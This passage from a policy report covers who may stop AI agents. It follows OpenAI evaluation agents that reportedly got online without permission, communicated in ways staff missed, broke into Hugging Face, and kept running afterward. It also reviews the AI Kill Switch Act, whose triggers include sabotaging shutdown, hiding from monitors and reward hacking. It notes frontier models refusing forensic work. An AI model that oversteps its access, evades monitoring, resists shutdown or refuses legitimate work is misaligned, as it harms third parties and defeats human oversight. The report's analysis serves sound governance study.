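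Whether a stop can be fully automatic depends more on the harm a false stop would do to other people than on the number of agents it would halt. OpenAI's internal evaluations serve no customers, so a false stop of all of them would mainly waste research time. Fully autonomous shutdown is therefore easier to defend there than in a service that hospitals use. If a wide danger would spread before anyone could read an alert, the system can stop automatically before a person reviews the case, as long as the stop stays in force until someone has done so.

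The payment company might divide the authority like this:

| What stops | Who may order it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| one call or one session | the gateway, automatically | a single alert |
| one agent | the gateway, or any clerk | an alert, or a payment that looks wrong |
| all 40 agents and their queued payments | any one of the five key holders | wrong payments whose source nobody can identify at once |
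| the model, for every customer | the provider | signs that the fault is in the model and affects other customers |

The company doesn't control the last row. Goryachev notes that a business running agents on someone else's model can revoke their credentials and take them offline, but its authority ends at its own systems. He recommends specifying in the contract which shutdown decisions belong to the vendor. He also asks companies who may stop an agent outside business hours and on what date someone last tested this.

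### Hugging Face: a stop without a source

People at OpenAI let the evaluations continue despite seeing warning signs. The people who stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face couldn't reach the agents behind it.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| late May | an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission | no adequate response followed, by OpenAI's own later judgement |
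| June 27 | an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents behaving suspiciously | on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI investigated an outage that agents had caused | staff repaired the affected service, and evaluations resumed |
| July 13 | Hugging Face could see an intruder but not who it was | it cut off the intruder's access |
| July 16 | still no known source | Hugging Face made the incident public |
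| July 17 | OpenAI knew of the incident only as a customer | it asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | an alert pointed to OpenAI's own evaluations | responders began stopping the runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | it blocked new runs |

The June entry comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the customer enquiry from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The date Hugging Face cut the access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

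Hugging Face's stop protected its own servers, but the agents kept running. From July 13 to July 19 they turned back to OpenAI's internal networks, and their owner recognised them only a week after Hugging Face's stop.

A legal power to order a halt would have been of little use that week, because nobody knew who owned the agents. Hugging Face needed a way to find the owner, such as an identity tag on the agents' traffic or a contact at each large developer who could check whether the activity came from that company. Agents using stolen credentials might well hide an identity tag, so the developer's own records are the better place to look.

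OpenAI had the opposite problem. In June its staff had an alert, and they had the authority and the technical means to end the evaluation, but they didn't understand what the alert meant. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it weeks before. In Perez's terms, the company had the knowledge, but it didn't count in the decision.

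The company's remedies fit that diagnosis. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It also reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company tested that monitoring on an incident it had already studied, and a page alerts staff without stopping the agents. The people alerted on June 27 also had a chance to act.

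### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez's study of some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm suggests that one company's failure was part of a wider pattern. He had two language models from different laboratories code each incident independently, under a protocol fixed in advance, and retained 1,213 incidents. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system.

He also asked what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible but didn't happen. For informational, economic and societal harms it was mostly legal or institutional authority, and for physical harms and agentic systems it was mostly the technical ability to stop. A law that only grants authority would therefore help least with the systems most like the payment agents. A better switch would do little about, for example, a harmful recommendation system that no regulator may order offline.

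The true share of successful stops may be higher than these figures suggest, because collections of incidents depend on what journalists and the public notice, and a system that someone stopped before it did harm probably never appears. A report may also leave out a stop that took place. Using models from two laboratories reduces the chance that the result depends on one model's tendencies, but both may make the same mistake on a vague news story. And "no stop" in 80% of incidents doesn't mean that a stop would have prevented 80% of the harm, since some of it happened in an instant.

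### The law in force

Perez also surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume.

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act cover stopping high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to give the people overseeing the system a way to halt it in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26(5) requires a company that uses such a system to suspend it if the company has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. "Reason to think" is a low threshold, which suits a stop.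 Neither article sets a time limit in minutes or mentions sub-agents.

Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI built into regulated products. The payment company's agents would probably fall outside both articles anyway, because paying suppliers isn't among the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

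The European Commission already has a different power over the models themselves. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to use Article 93 to order the provider of a general-purpose model to limit the model's availability in the EU, take it off the market or recall it. The Next Web describes this as the authority that American legislators are still trying to create. But it is slower and less precise than an emergency stop. Taking a model off the market doesn't halt copies elsewhere, and it may not affect a model that was never on sale. The Next Web notes that even the duty to report serious incidents may not cover the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI says the main model involved was internal. It is unknown whether the Commission has ever used Article 93.

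Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The term is closer to machine-safety language than anything in the European text, but Perez's finding about coordination, preservation and restarting also applies to Korea.

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. Perez finds that state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a system. In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. An executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of agents but doesn't settle who may order a halt. When the government wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended that month, it used export controls.

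### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main attempt to fill this gap is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would order a company to act, and the company would carry out the order on its own systems. Officials would not get a switch of their own.

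The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system and offers it to others, if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

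Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output (inference);
- terminate users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

All four act at the service that runs the model. None affects a token that an agent already holds or a payment already in a queue. Perez's own proposal goes further and includes both a duty to maintain a stop at every site where people can halt an agentic system and an emergency power over infrastructure.

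The bill would also require the department to consider, though not necessarily adopt, a range of measures matched to the severity of the risk. The mildest is throttling, which means slowing the model, limiting users' access or cutting its computing power. Others are disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to weigh whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Such a framework would allow a narrower stop than the June suspension, which was total.

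#### What triggers an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
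- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last item is very broad. Read literally, it might cover an agent that pads its results to get a better score, a common behavior known as reward hacking. Keeping small cases out would depend mainly on the requirement that an order be proportionate.

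In another respect the trigger is narrow, because events during structured testing don't count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill might therefore not cover the breach, even though its sponsors cited that case most. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an attack on another company no longer fits that definition.

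The reporting deadline could also delay use of the emergency power. A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it, and officials might not hear of it any other way before then.

#### After the order

A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Preserving the weights lets investigators test later why the model behaved as it did. The company would have to store them securely, since somebody could restart a preserved model. The department would then verify compliance through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic review.

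The order would stay in force during an appeal. The company would have 48 hours after receiving it to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. If the Secretary did not respond, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. These rights belong only to the covered company, not to the payment company whose 40 agents might have stopped along with the model.

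The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order. Even if a company fixed the fault and proved it had done so, nothing in the bill would entitle it to restart.

A violation could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it breaches the emergency provisions. For a company at the $500 million threshold, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue from the technology. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from the technology would take in more than the maximum fine each day, so it could in principle pay the fine and keep running. The department could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to issue its own order. That is probably the stronger threat for the largest companies.

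### Supporters and critics

Congressman Ted Lieu argues that powerful systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting them down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI support the bill. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a press article republished by Lieu's office, makes the simplest case for it. Many companies let the government preview their models, but nothing requires them to keep a way to shut those models off.

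The June suspension strengthens this argument, because the government stopped two models anyway, under a directive it never published. Anthropic accepted at the time that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as Perez quotes it. The bill would provide written triggers, a report to Congress and a court. It would do less for transparency, because freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit.

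The bill would improve officials' access to evidence by letting the department subpoena documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to release the logs of their 2026 incidents to the members of Congress who asked for them. Anthropic also didn't say how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Congressman Greg Casar's office.

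Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Reason, 2026). The Hugging Face case supports him, because the victim had ended the intrusion a week before anyone could have identified the company to order. His objection applies less to the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, which would be useful to the company even if no official ever gave an order.

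Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. Any minimum standard can have this effect, which is a reason to set the standard by results, such as a measured stopping time in a drill. The bill leaves those details to later rules. Its text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI acknowledged its part, which is evidence against Reason's suggestion that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The sponsors did, however, use the incident to promote the bill.

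The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, warns that companies and governments may turn to Chinese models if they expect American ones to disappear through an opaque government process. The senators point out that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but this is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. Their stronger example is that the victim of the OpenAI breach had to use a Chinese model while responding to it, because safeguards meant to prevent attacks made American frontier models refuse too much of the forensic work.

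The senators' concern doesn't clearly count for or against the bill. Published triggers and a right of appeal would make a stop more predictable than the June directive was, but a standing power to order shutdowns could make buyers expect shutdowns more often.

On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January. Otherwise it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A dispute over state regulation may also slow it down. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would bar states from adding certain obligations, such as audits and incident reports, while Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.
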